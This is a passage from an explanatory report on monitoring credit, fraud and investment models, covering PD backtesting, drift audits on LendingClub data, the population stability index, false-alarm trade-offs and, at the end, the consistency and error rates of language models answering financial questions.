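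For 1,000 borrowers and a PD of 1%, the limit is 1.52%, so the forecast fails the test if 16 or more borrowers default. In Tasche's example, a grade like this has 19 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the chance of 19 or more defaults is 0.7%, and the bank should conclude that its forecast was too low. If the correlation between the borrowers' financial strength is just 5%, the chance rises to 11.1%, and the evidence that the forecast was too low is weak.

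Having more borrowers doesn't solve this problem. In the European Banking Authority staff paper *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026) simulated correct models with a PD of 5% and a correlation of 5%. The test should have rejected about 5% of them, but it rejected 21.9% with 500 borrowers and 36.8% with 10,000. A large portfolio averages out the luck of individual borrowers but not the state of the economy, and the formula attributes all of the remaining variation to errors in the model.

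They then tested real models, using data from 2017 to 2024 on loans to small and medium-sized companies at 45 EU banks. Each of their 2,250 observations is one grade at one bank in one year. They repeated the test, allowing for correlation between borrowers and for persistence, the tendency of one bad year to follow another.

| Assumed correlation and persistence | Grades that failed | Share of lending in those grades |
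|---|---|---|
| None | 301 (13.4%) | 16.7% |
| 5% and 40% | 127 (5.6%) | 5.5% |
| 5% and 80% | 83 (3.7%) | 3.5% |
| 10% and 80% | 64 (2.8%) | 2.9% |

The share of lending with a failed model can fall by about four-fifths depending on the values assumed for two numbers, which eight years of data are too few to estimate. Casellina and colleagues consider the lower figures more realistic, based on earlier research. In the last two rows, fewer than 5% of grades failed, which is no more than chance could produce if every forecast were exactly right. But banks tend to forecast cautiously. Their predicted default probabilities averaged about 1.5 times the actual default rate, which should have kept chance failures well below 5%. The results are therefore compatible with a few bad models among many cautious ones.

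A pass or fail is also a poor measure of an error's size. One grade in the data had 9,493 borrowers and a PD of 1.54%, and 166 of them (1.75%) defaulted. The grade failed, and about €29 billion of lending counted as miscalibrated, though it would have passed with a handful fewer defaults. The paper therefore calculates how much capital the banks would need if they raised the failing PDs just enough to pass. Their main capital ratio would fall by 0.04 to 0.10 percentage points, a small change for the banking system as a whole, but at three of the 45 banks it would fall by more than half a percentage point.

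Testing many grades separately creates false alarms. A bank that runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one failure even if all 20 forecasts are right. Banks can reduce this problem by testing all grades jointly or by looking at several years together. Because supervisors worry mainly about banks holding too little capital, these tests detect only probabilities that are too low. A model that overstates risk passes easily, even though customers then pay too much or are refused loans.

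### An audit of loans from 2013 and 2016

When a lender's model goes wrong, recalibration may be enough if only the general level of defaults has changed. If different kinds of people now default, the lender probably needs a new model. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, designed tests to tell the two cases apart. They use "supervision drift" to mean a change in the relationship between a borrower's details and the recorded outcome. They fixed their thresholds and rules of interpretation before looking at the results, so that they could not adjust them to fit.

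The researchers used public data from LendingClub, a US online lender. They trained three types of model on 134,804 loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The recorded default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3% between the two years.

As in the three-grade example above, the three models ranked the 2016 loans slightly better than the 2013 loans held back from training. Their AUCs were between 0.612 and 0.652 on the 2013 loans and between 0.622 and 0.659 on the 2016 loans.

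The predicted probabilities were very inaccurate. The researchers sorted the loans into ten equal groups by predicted risk and found an average gap of 7.1 to 8.1 percentage points between predicted and actual default rates, about the same as the rise in the default rate. They then shifted all the predictions by a single amount, on a scale that keeps the borrowers in the same order, so that the average matched the actual 2016 rate. This reduced the gap to between 0.5 and 2.9 points. The shift was only a diagnosis, because it used outcomes that lenders could not have known when making the loans.

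On its own, another common measure, the Brier score, would have misleadingly suggested that the predictions had become much worse. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. It worsened by 0.047 to 0.049. If a lender had ignored every borrower's details and given everyone the correct average default rate, its score would also have worsened by 0.047, because outcomes are harder to predict when defaults are more common.

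To check for a deeper change, the researchers trained new models on 2016 loans and compared them with the 2013 models on the same 58,612 loans. The new models' AUCs were only 0.008 to 0.016 higher, so training on 2016 loans barely improved how the models ranked loans by default risk. The links between individual inputs and default had changed somewhat more than chance would explain, but by less than the researchers had defined as high.

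They also tested whether their method could detect a change by altering some of the 2016 outcomes according to an artificial rule. When the rule changed 1.5% or 4.6% of outcomes, the tests did not clearly detect it. When it changed 9.2%, they detected it clearly for only one of the three model types. The audit is therefore fairly good evidence against a large change in who defaults, but it could easily have missed a small one. A modest change would also be hard to detect because the models had found only weak relationships to begin with.

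Even the rise in defaults may be partly due to which loans are in the public data. The data leave out loans that were still being repaid when the records ended. A loan that defaulted after six months could therefore be included, while one repaid on schedule was included only if its last instalment came before the records ended. If many of the 2016 loans were still being repaid, the data would overstate the default rate for that year's loans. Shoeibi and colleagues could not check this, because the data include neither the length of each loan nor the date the records ended.

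### Outcomes that arrive late

No lender can fully check predictions about its newest loans, because their outcomes are not known yet. If a model predicts the chance of default within a year, the lender cannot fully test January's predictions until the following January. A fault that starts in January can affect a year of lending before the first complete backtest, and losses may take even longer to appear in a good economy.

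Card and payment fraud comes to light sooner, but a detection system decides in a fraction of a second, and the bank usually learns of a fraud only when the customer disputes the payment or an investigation ends. Disputes can arrive months later, according to *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a fraud model at the payments company Ant International. Confirmed cases are also scarce, and the training data for one of the company's digital-wallet businesses contained only 732.

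In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls the time between a decision and its outcome the blind period. Payment firms commonly wait 120 days or more before judging a fraud model. Regulated firms also need time to test a new model before releasing it, and six months or longer can pass between suspecting a problem and confirming it.

Waiting for outcomes is complicated because some arrive later than others. Banks learn of frauds fairly quickly, but mostly accept a payment as genuine only after a fixed period without a complaint, according to *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024). Suppose a model let through 100 frauds in March and customers have reported 60 of them by the end of April. If the bank treats every other payment as genuine, it will undercount the frauds the model missed by 40%. If it counts only payments with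 a final label, it will include most of the frauds but few of the genuine payments, so fraud will look far too common. The bank can avoid both errors by comparing months at the same age, such as March's reports after 30 days with February's after 30 days.

### Outcomes that never arrive

Some predictions cannot be checked because the model's decision prevents the outcome. For example, a lender cannot find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) explains that lenders therefore build and test their models on accepted applicants, who are not typical of all applicants.

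This distorts the measures as well as the model. If the lender in the three-grade example rejects everyone in grade C, it can calculate the AUC only from grades A and B. The result is 0.658 instead of 0.722, although the model is the same. Another lender that used the model to accept all three grades would report the higher figure, and comparing the two figures would be meaningless.

Comparing predictions with outcomes also misses good borrowers whom the model wrongly rejects, because they leave no repayment record. If the model wrongly accepts a bad borrower, the default eventually appears in the lender's records. The Equifax fault lowered some people's scores, and a lender looking only at defaults would never have found any who were refused loans as a result.

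Lenders can try to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. Kozodoi found that this did little to improve the models. Correcting the test to account for the missing applicants was more useful, and using the corrected test to decide how many people to accept raised estimated profit by about 8%.

A lender could also get the missing evidence by accepting a random sample of the people it would normally reject. In the example, it might lend $10,000 each to 500 applicants in grade C. It would expect 50 defaults and see about 100, more than enough to show that the model was wrong. The defaults would cost it about $600,000, less the interest it earned from the other loans. They would also damage the credit records of about 100 people whose ability to repay the lender had good reason to doubt.

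Fraud screening has the same problem. A customer will probably complain if the bank lets a fraudulent payment through, but when the bank blocks a payment, it often cannot tell whether the payment would have been fraudulent. *SR-Fraud* (2026) proposes a system that revises its own blocking rules. The system scores payments from 1 to 5 and normally blocks those scoring 4 or 5. To estimate how many of the 4s are genuine, it uses the known outcomes of certain similar payments that scored 3. The estimate is only as good as the similarity between the two groups, and their different scores reflect some difference between them.

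Bank of America had an easier task when it tested alerts just below its threshold, because investigators could review those cases. A bank can check blocked payments in a similar way by calling the customers. It will learn about honest customers who answer, but it will learn less about those who have already given up and used another card.

### Why returns are a slow alarm

Asset managers get an outcome every day, but each one contains very little information. The usual measure of a strategy's success is the Sharpe ratio, which is its average yearly return above the interest on cash divided by the standard deviation of its yearly returns. A strategy that earns an average of 10% a year above cash with a standard deviation of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 1, which would please most managers.

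Suppose the strategy stops working and its true Sharpe ratio falls to 0. The manager wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time if the strategy is still good, and has an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is not. Over *T* years, luck gives the measured Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1/√*T*. A false-alarm rate of 5% puts the alarm level 1.645 of these standard deviations below 1. An 80% chance of detection puts it 0.84 of them above 0. The two distances must add up to the whole gap between 1 and 0:

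(1.645 + 0.84) ÷ √*T* = 1, so *T* = 2.485² ≈ 6.2 years

After 6.2 years, the manager would raise the alarm if the measured Sharpe ratio was below about 0.34. By then, a $1 billion fund with these returns would have missed out on about $620 million of expected gains, ignoring compounding.

Using daily figures doesn't shorten the wait. They help a manager measure how much returns vary, but the average return over six years depends almost entirely on the fund's value at the start and end, however often it is recorded. Smaller declines take much longer to detect, and the same test needs about 25 years to detect a fall from 1 to 0.5, longer than many funds exist. Detection is quick only for exceptional strategies, where a fall from 2 to 0 takes about a year and a half to detect.

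These figures are optimistic because they assume that volatility is steady and that the manager knows when the decline began and tests only once. In practice, managers look at returns all the time, and repeating a 5% test every month raises the chance of a false alarm well above 5%. Even if AXA Rosenberg's fault had reduced a Sharpe ratio from 1 to 0, a test of this kind over the 26 months it went unnoticed would have had only about a 43% chance of detecting it.

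### What managers can check sooner

Managers can get answers faster by checking whether the portfolio matches the one the model was supposed to produce. Luck has little effect on this check, so a single day's data may be enough.

The simplest check is to compare holdings with the model's target portfolio and the client's limits. If the target for a stock is 2% of the fund but the fund holds only 0.2%, someone has to explain the difference, regardless of how the stock has performed since.

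Holdings can match the target and still be wrong, because the model may have produced a bad target. Managers therefore add up the portfolio's risk exposures, which are how much it depends on factors such as particular industries, countries and interest rates. At AXA Rosenberg, comparing industry exposures with the intended range each month could have given strong evidence of the fault long before the returns did.

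Attribution splits a fund's return into its sources. The manager multiplies the size of each exposure by the return on that industry or factor, adds up the results, and compares the total with the fund's return. Suppose a fund that claims to profit from picking individual stocks falls 3 percentage points behind its benchmark in a month. It holds 15 percentage points more in energy shares than the benchmark does, and energy returns 12 percentage points less than the rest of the market. That accounts for 0.15 × 12 = 1.8 points of the shortfall. Over half the shortfall therefore came from a bet on energy, and the manager can ask whether anyone meant to make it. A large unexplained remainder may mean that the analysis missed a risk or used a wrong price.

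Banks must run a formal version of this check on trading desks where they use their own models to set capital. The Basel Committee requires each desk to compare two daily profit-or-loss figures for the same unchanged positions, one from the risk model and one from the bank's main pricing system. If the risk model leaves out something that moves prices, the figures will diverge. Over 250 days, a desk is in the green zone if the rank correlation between the two sets of figures is above 0.80 and their distributions differ by less than 0.09 at the widest point. A correlation below 0.70 or a difference above 0.12 puts the desk in the red zone, where it must use the regulators' standard formula instead of its model. The ECB (2026), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, covers both this test and backtesting in the market-risk chapter of its guide to internal models.

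The fastest check is to reconcile what the model ordered with what the firm sent to the market, what it bought or sold, and what it held at the end of the day. Software can do this continuously. The counter that Knight Capital's programmers moved out of Power Peg was a check of this type.

Reconciliation finds only departures from the instructions. At Two Sigma, an employee changed the models, so the trades could have matched the instructions even though the instructions were wrong. To catch such a change, a firm has to compare the live model's settings with the last approved version. If the settings, holdings, exposures and trades are all as intended but the strategy no longer works, the manager has to rely on returns to detect the problem.

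## Warning signs before outcomes are known

A lender that must wait a year for defaults can look for problems sooner by checking the model's input data, the mix of applicants, the decisions, and the reactions of staff and customers. These checks don't directly measure whether the predictions are right, but they give results within minutes or weeks, and many faults show up in them long before the first borrower defaults.

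### Checks on the data feed

Bad data is one of the most common reasons live models fail. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 people who work on live machine-learning systems. Three groups were in banking and one was at a financial technology company. Data problems were the dominant type of failure and came up in six of the seven groups.

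The simplest checks cover one field at a time. Software counts the records in which the field is missing, compares each value with the possible range (0 to 120 for an age, for example), and looks up when the source was last updated. The firm can run these checks before the model scores anyone and send faulty records to a person instead of the model.

A range check can miss a change of units. When monthly incomes replace annual ones, an applicant's recorded income may be $5,000 instead of $60,000, which is low but possible. But the median for all applicants will fall by the same proportion overnight, and no real group of borrowers changes that fast. A lender that compares each day's median with the previous month's would notice on the first day. A similar comparison might have exposed the unit error at AXA Rosenberg.

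Missing data may also look like valid data. Many systems match customers' records across several tables and enter a zero when they find no match. If one table's customer numbers change format, thousands of borrowers may suddenly appear to have no missed payments. Checks for empty fields and impossible values would not detect this error, so the lender also has to monitor the share of zeros.

Stale data is even harder to spot, because an old file still passes the tests it passed when it was new. The lender has to check the file's date and whether the values that should have changed did. Some models at Equifax used a fixed date, so a value such as the number of days since a missed payment would have stopped growing.

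Few of the focus groups covered the whole path from source to decision. Six tracked the model's outputs and five tracked its inputs at scoring time, but only two systematically tracked the source tables, where many faults begin. Different teams often own different stages, and the people who run the model may rely on another department to test its data. One team at an online retailer found after a few months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data.

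### The population stability index

Even if the data are correct, the applicants may have changed. Statisticians call a change in the mix of cases input drift, and lenders usually measure it with the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts applicants into bins, for example by income or credit score, and compares each bin's share of applicants today with its share when the model was built:

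PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

The sum runs over all the bins, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a lender has five risk grades, from A (safest) to E (riskiest), and expects 20% of applicants in each:

| Grade | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
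| B | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| C | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| E | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.135 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no contribution is negative and changes in different bins can't cancel out. The index therefore doesn't show the direction of a change. If 30% of applicants were in grade A and 10% in grade E, the index would still be 0.135, although the lender would be getting safer applicants instead of riskier ones.

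By convention, an index below 0.10 means no substantial change, 0.10 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. The example therefore counts as a small change, although the riskiest grade has grown by half. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) trace these thresholds to a rule of thumb from Edward Lewis, who wrote an introductory book on credit scoring in the 1990s.

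The thresholds are the same for any number of applicants and bins, even though both numbers affect how large an index chance alone can produce. If the applicant population has not changed, the index multiplied by the number of applicants roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of bins minus one. With ten bins and 100 applicants, chance alone produces an index of 0.135 or more about one time in seven. With 10,000 applicants, it would almost never produce an index above 0.01.

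A large bank that replaced the marks with a test of statistical significance would have the opposite problem of constant alarms about trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a lender whose 100,000 applicants were half men when it built the model and are now 50.5% men. A standard test finds this change statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.15%, but no lender would rebuild a model over half a percentage point.

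They suggest a measure that is easier to interpret, the overlap between the two distributions. The lender adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. In the example, the overlap is 10 + 15 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 85%, so 15% of applicants would have to change grade to match the old mix. The overlap can also be calculated when a bin is empty, whereas the PSI becomes infinite. But a manager still has to decide how much change is too much, and that should depend on how much money the model's decisions put at risk.

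Lenders need to apply these measures to each input as well as to the final score. If applicants' incomes and debts both rise, the two changes can offset each other, and the average predicted risk can stay the same even though the model is now scoring a different kind of borrower.

### The same applicants with twice the defaults

Suppose exactly 20% of applicants are still in each grade, but an economic shock has doubled the default rate in every grade. Each actual share equals its expected share, so each grade contributes 0 × ln(1) = 0 and the index is 0, which indicates a perfectly stable population. The index is the most widely used warning measure in credit scoring, but it does not detect that the lender's losses are about to double.

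*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) demonstrates this with 1.37 million LendingClub loans. A simple model trained on loans from 2008 scored the loans from each of the next ten years. Solozobov then swapped defaults and repayments in the recorded outcomes of some loans, starting with 3% in 2009 and reaching 25% from 2013. The test covered four measures: the PSI of the scores, the PSI of the inputs, and two measures of the model's confidence. None of these measures uses outcomes, so none changed in any year, and the experiment mainly confirms that the software worked as intended.

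On the unaltered data, the inputs' PSI was above 0.50 every year, twice the usual mark for a substantial change, and the combined warning was at its highest level from 2011 onwards. A manager would have received the same alarm for eight years in a row and could not have used it to tell which years were dangerous. Between 2013 and 2016, the PSI of the scores fell from 1.03 to 0.70 while the recorded default rate rose from 16% to 24%. This was a harsh test, because few lenders would use a 2008 model for ten years without updating it or the population they compare it with. On six months of online-payment data, where the customers changed little, the inputs' PSI stayed below 0.07.

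### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

A lender can go further than measuring input drift and estimate what the drift will do to its results. Suppose the default rates in the five grades have been 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%. With 20% of applicants in each grade, the overall rate would be 6.2%. With the new mix, it would be:

0.10 × 1% + 0.15 × 2% + 0.20 × 4% + 0.25 × 8% + 0.30 × 16% = 8.0%

With the mix reversed, it would be 4.4%. The calculation therefore separates two changes that have the same PSI.

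Statisticians call this approach importance weighting. Each past case counts more if cases like it are now more common and less if they are now rarer, so a past borrower in grade E counts 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 times and one in grade A counts half. The lender can use the same weights to estimate the model's AUC, its error rate or any other measure on today's applicants. The method assumes that people with the same inputs still behave as they used to.

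A bank can also use a model's own probabilities to estimate its precision before any customer calls. If a fraud model blocks 100 payments with an average fraud probability of 70%, the bank can expect about 70 of them to be fraudulent and 30 to be genuine. According to *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022), which uses this method, the probabilities must be well calibrated and there must be no concept drift. If there is drift, the method may understate how much the model's performance has changed. The method is also somewhat circular, because a bank that doubts its model's probabilities is using them to check the model.

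Both methods fail when default rates double for the same applicants. Because the mix of applicants hasn't changed, the weights and the model's probabilities stay the same, and the lender still expects 6.2% of borrowers to default when 12.4% will. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) includes a proof that no method can estimate accuracy on new cases without assuming something about how they differ from the old ones. Here, the same inputs could come from borrowers who default at the old rate or at twice that rate, and the model's accuracy would be different in each case.

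An estimate based on a wrong assumption can be worse than no estimate. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. They simulated a real drop in customer activity and a data error that looked like one, in which a failed match between tables replaced the activity figures of half the customers with zeros, as in the missed-payments example.

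They then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1 that combines the share of flagged customers who left with the share of departing customers the model had flagged. They compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which pairs each current record with a past one and assumes that only the recorded inputs have changed, not the customers. The table gives the average error over 30 simulated samples.

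| Simulated change | Assuming the F1 score has not changed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only for the type of change it assumed. When both changes happened at once, a manager would have done better to assume nothing had changed. Importance weighting failed on the faulty data because it treated customers with a false zero as inactive.

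Leest and colleagues propose first finding data faults by recording whether each step in the data pipeline worked. The firm then recreates those faults in old data with known outcomes, adjusts for the change in customers, and measures how the model performs. This generally gave better estimates in their tests, which used real data with simulated faults, but it would still fail under concept drift. The firm can also see how much accuracy it would regain by repairing each fault, which helps it decide what to fix first.

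### Approval rates and second models

Managers can also watch the system's decisions. If the lender in the example rejects grades D and E, the change in applicants will raise its rejection rate from 40% to 55%. The rejection rate is available the same day, and anyone at the firm can understand it. Four of the seven focus groups tracked the actions their systems took. A change in actions can also reveal a faulty cut-off or business rule, which no check on the model's inputs would find.

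But a change in the approval rate doesn't identify its cause. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, describes a similar case in which a website's younger users suddenly seem to visit less often. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have changed the mix of visitors for a few weeks, which is harmless. A competitor's sale may have changed how young people behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or somebody may have changed the format of the data, in which case the feed needs repair. An engineer can't tell which happened from the alert alone, and has to check the marketing calendar and the error logs.

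Comparing the model with a second one can reveal more, and is how the fault at AXA Rosenberg was found. Some firms do this continuously. The payments company Adyen runs extra models in the background to see where their outputs differ, according to Solozobov. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) designed a formal alarm that uses disagreement between models and is meant to stay off when inputs change in harmless ways. They tested it on standard benchmarks and hospital data, not on loans or payments.

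A second model helps most if it has its own code and data, because two models that share a faulty feed will go wrong together. Solozobov also suggests that disagreement between the models can reveal concept drift, but it can't if neither model changes and the applicants stay the same. The models will then disagree exactly as often as before, however many borrowers default. To detect the drift, the lender has to keep retraining one of the models on recent outcomes, and the comparison is only as current as those outcomes.

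### Overrides, complaints and missed first payments

People can notice concept drift early because they know things not in the model's inputs. An underwriter may know that the largest employer in town is closing, while the model has only last month's payslips. If the underwriter then rejects applicants the model would accept, the lender can count these overrides.

Suppose underwriters review 400 cases a week and normally override the model in 5% of them, or 20 cases. If they decide each case independently, the standard deviation is about 4.4. A week with 40 overrides is therefore more than four standard deviations above normal, which gives the lender strong evidence within a week that something has changed. The model may have changed, but managers may also have told staff to approve more loans, or a new team may be more cautious. To tell these causes apart, the lender needs to record the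 reason for each override and whether the underwriter approved or rejected the application. Underwriters also see mostly borderline cases, so overrides provide little information about the applications that software approves or rejects automatically.

Much of this knowledge reaches the people who run the model through informal channels. A member of one focus group said that "our colleagues are our monitoring tool", and others described learning of faults from angry phone calls. These reports are valuable, but they depend on somebody knowing whom to call, and no one can analyse trends in the calls unless they are logged.

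Customers complain about some errors far more than others. A cardholder whose payment fails at the till knows immediately that something is wrong. A borrower who was wrongly approved has no reason to complain, and the people affected by Equifax's fault had little chance of noticing it. When customers complain, the firm may still blame something else, as AXA Rosenberg did. Complaints are most useful when staff sort them by product, date and type of decision, so that 30 similar ones in the days after a software release stand out.

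Lenders can also monitor early repayment problems. Suppose a lender makes 4,000 loans a month, and 40 borrowers (1%) normally miss their first payment. If the doubling of risk affects early payments too, about 80 will miss it. The normal count has a standard deviation of about 6, so the lender would have strong evidence within a month or two of making the loans, instead of after a year. A missed payment is not a default, and some borrowers who later default will pay on time at first, but this measure would respond to the shock, unlike the PSI.

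### False alarms

All these checks produce false alarms, and a firm that adds more checks will get more false alarms. If a bank ran independent tests on 14 inputs every day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would get at least one on about half of all days. Staff who get a false alarm every other day will soon stop reading the alerts and may miss a real warning, as Knight Capital's staff did.

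Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry sources and found only one that aimed to prevent alert fatigue. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, a paper from American Express, Tan, Shih and Yang (2025) say that false alarms are extremely challenging to control when a firm repeatedly checks very large datasets without knowing the outcomes.

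In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (July 2026), Singh measured false alarms by simulating 30 days of monitoring on a public dataset with incomes and 14 inputs for about 30,000 people. Each day's cases were a random sample from the same dataset, so the underlying population never changed and every alarm was false. Singh compared five methods and repeated each simulation five times. The table shows two of the methods, the PSI (with ten bins and an alert threshold of 0.2) and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

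| Cases per day | False-alarm days out of 30, PSI | False-alarm days out of 30, Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 300 or more | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |

The chi-square approximation explains why the PSI did so badly with 50 cases. With ten bins, chance alone gives each of the 14 inputs an average index of 9 ÷ 50 = 0.18, just below the threshold. But for 150 cases, the approximation predicts far fewer alarms than Singh found. Rare values may account for the difference, since the index jumps when a bin is almost empty.

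Singh also simulated drift by gradually increasing people's ages over ten days, with 200 cases a day. When the increase reached 20 years, the PSI raised an alarm on 84% of the days with drift and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on 90%, and both took two to three days to raise the first alarm. When the increase reached only 5 years, the PSI raised an alarm on 40% of the days with drift and took about five days to raise the first, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised one on 30% and took about seven days. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, had few false alarms but never detected the drift, so a low rate of false alarms is not enough to show that a method works.

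The study uses only one dataset, which is not from a bank. Its detailed results also do not support Singh's claim that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms. The correction makes each test stricter to allow for the number of tests, but the counts are identical with and without it.

A large bank scores far more than 200 applicants a day, but it may still have this problem when it divides them into segments. Four of the seven focus groups tracked customer segments separately, because a fault that affects one region or product can disappear in the overall average. A bank with 5,000 applicants a day and 50 segments has about 100 applicants in each, and the PSI raised a false alarm on 29 days out of 30 with samples of that size. The bank can combine several days' applicants before calculating the index, but it will notice real changes later.

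A team can also require two warning signs at once before it treats a change as important. The financial technology team in the focus groups did this, looking for several signals that moved together, such as a rise in missing values and a shift in the model's predictions. If two independent checks each give a false alarm on 5% of days, both will do so on only 0.25% of days. But a team that requires both will miss any fault that affects only one of them.

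### How stricter thresholds delay detection

Raising an alert threshold reduces false alarms but gives a real fault more time to do damage. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) measured this trade-off in two simulations. They ran each simulation for 500 periods, with a sudden fault at period 300, and repeated each setting 30 times. The monitors raised an alarm when a measure moved more than a chosen number of standard deviations from its normal level.

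The first simulation models a trading program that makes slightly smaller trades when trading costs rise. After the fault, it reacts to costs six times as strongly, but its trades stay within the firm's position limit, so a check on the limit would not detect the fault. The monitor measures how closely trade size follows costs over the last 20 periods. The more accurate version also reruns the program with different costs and everything else unchanged.

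The other example is a fraud model that handles 1,000 payments per period, about 4% of them fraudulent. After retraining, it gives higher fraud scores to a group that makes 30% of the payments, though the group is no more likely to commit fraud. The bank adjusts the cut-off so that the model still declines about 12.5% of all payments. Honest customers in the group now have 25% of their payments declined, up from 11%, while the rate for other honest customers falls to 5%.

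In the main example, neither the overall decline rate nor fraud losses set off an alarm in the 200 periods after the fault. The monitor that did detect it tracks the ratio of each wrong decision's cost to the size of the model's forecast error. This ratio falls when more of the model's mistakes are made with confidence and fewer are on close calls.

| Alert threshold (standard deviations) | Trading: average delay, periods | Trading: false alarms, share of periods | Fraud: faults detected | Fraud: average delay when detected, periods | Weaker fraud fault: detected |
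|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3 | 2.3% | 100% | 17.9 | 83% |
| 4 | 5.5 | 1.0% | 100% | 35.1 | 43% |
| 5 | 8.3 | 0.3% | 80% | 82.7 | 13% |

The trading monitor detected every fault. Raising its threshold from 3 to 5 standard deviations removed almost nine-tenths of the false alarms and delayed detection by only four more periods. A version without access to the program, which could observe only costs and trades, took about three times as long to detect faults. A firm might have to monitor a vendor's system this way.

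Raising the alarm threshold did much more harm with the fraud monitor. Going from 3 to 4 standard deviations reduced false alarms from 0.4% of periods to none, but it doubled the detection delay, adding 17 periods. The fault causes about 40 extra wrongly declined payments per period in the affected group, so the longer delay would mean about 700 more. At 5 standard deviations, the monitor missed one fault in five, and even at 4 it missed most of the weaker faults.

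The real delay would be longer, because this monitor needs records of which payments were fraudulent. If each period is a day and the bank waits 60 days for customers' disputes, the fastest setting would detect the fault after about 78 days. Aldridge and Krawciw suggest using a separate measure of the model's internal confidence during the wait, but they did not test it in these simulations. Every simulated fault was sudden, and a gradual change could take longer to detect. They designed both the monitors and the faults, and have not tried either monitor on a real firm's data.

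A firm can choose a threshold by comparing the cost of false alarms with the cost of late detection. The lender described earlier lost $24,000 a day to its fault. If it has such a fault once every two years, a stricter threshold that delays detection by 20 days would lose it an average of 0.5 × 20 × $24,000 = $240,000 a year. If that threshold also prevents five false alarms a year, each costing $5,000 to investigate, it would save $25,000 a year. The lender should therefore keep the looser threshold, provided that staff still investigate every alarm.

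## Checking generated text and agents' actions

A bank can backtest a default model because each prediction is a number that can be compared with the loan's eventual outcome. If a chatbot tells a customer that the early repayment charge on a mortgage is 3% until March 2028, that statement isn't a prediction, so no later outcome will show whether it was correct. Its accuracy is already settled when the customer sees it, and it may be only partly correct, with the right charge but the wrong date.

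The chatbot may also answer the same question differently an hour later, and an outside provider can change the underlying model without the bank retraining or releasing anything. The US guidance on model risk leaves out generative AI, so banks there must design their own checks. Other countries' rules may not fit well either. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed model-risk guidelines from five countries in *Managing explanations*, written for the Bank for International Settlements. They concluded that regulators may have written many of the guidelines without advanced AI in mind, and that third-party models make them even harder to apply.

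### Asking the same question again

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, gave five models the same financial tasks 16 times each. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero. On questions about banks' annual reports, two small models, Granite-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, produced identical text every time. The rate was 75% for Llama-3.3-70B, 56% for Mistral Medium and 12.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. A single changed character counted as a different answer, so the facts probably changed less often than the text did. With only 16 runs, the true rate for GPT-OSS-120B could be anywhere from 3.5% to 36%.

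Research traces much of the variation in a model's answers to the provider's servers, which process customers' requests in batches. The size of a batch slightly alters the calculations, so an answer can depend on how busy the service is.

A bank could ask a model the same question several times and review the answers that disagree, but this would miss errors that the model repeats every time. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three small open models on about 6,100 questions that require calculations from company filings. Wang then took every question a model had got wrong and a random sample of those it had got right, asked the model each one eight more times, and adjusted the results for the sampling. Among answers that matched all eight repeats, between 15% and 23% were wrong, depending on the model. These repeated errors made up about 62% of Qwen3-8B's errors, so a bank that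 reviewed only inconsistent answers would have missed most of that model's errors. For Llama-3.1-8B the share was about 13%, because its answers were much less consistent. All three models are far smaller than the best current ones, which may behave differently.

### Recent error rates

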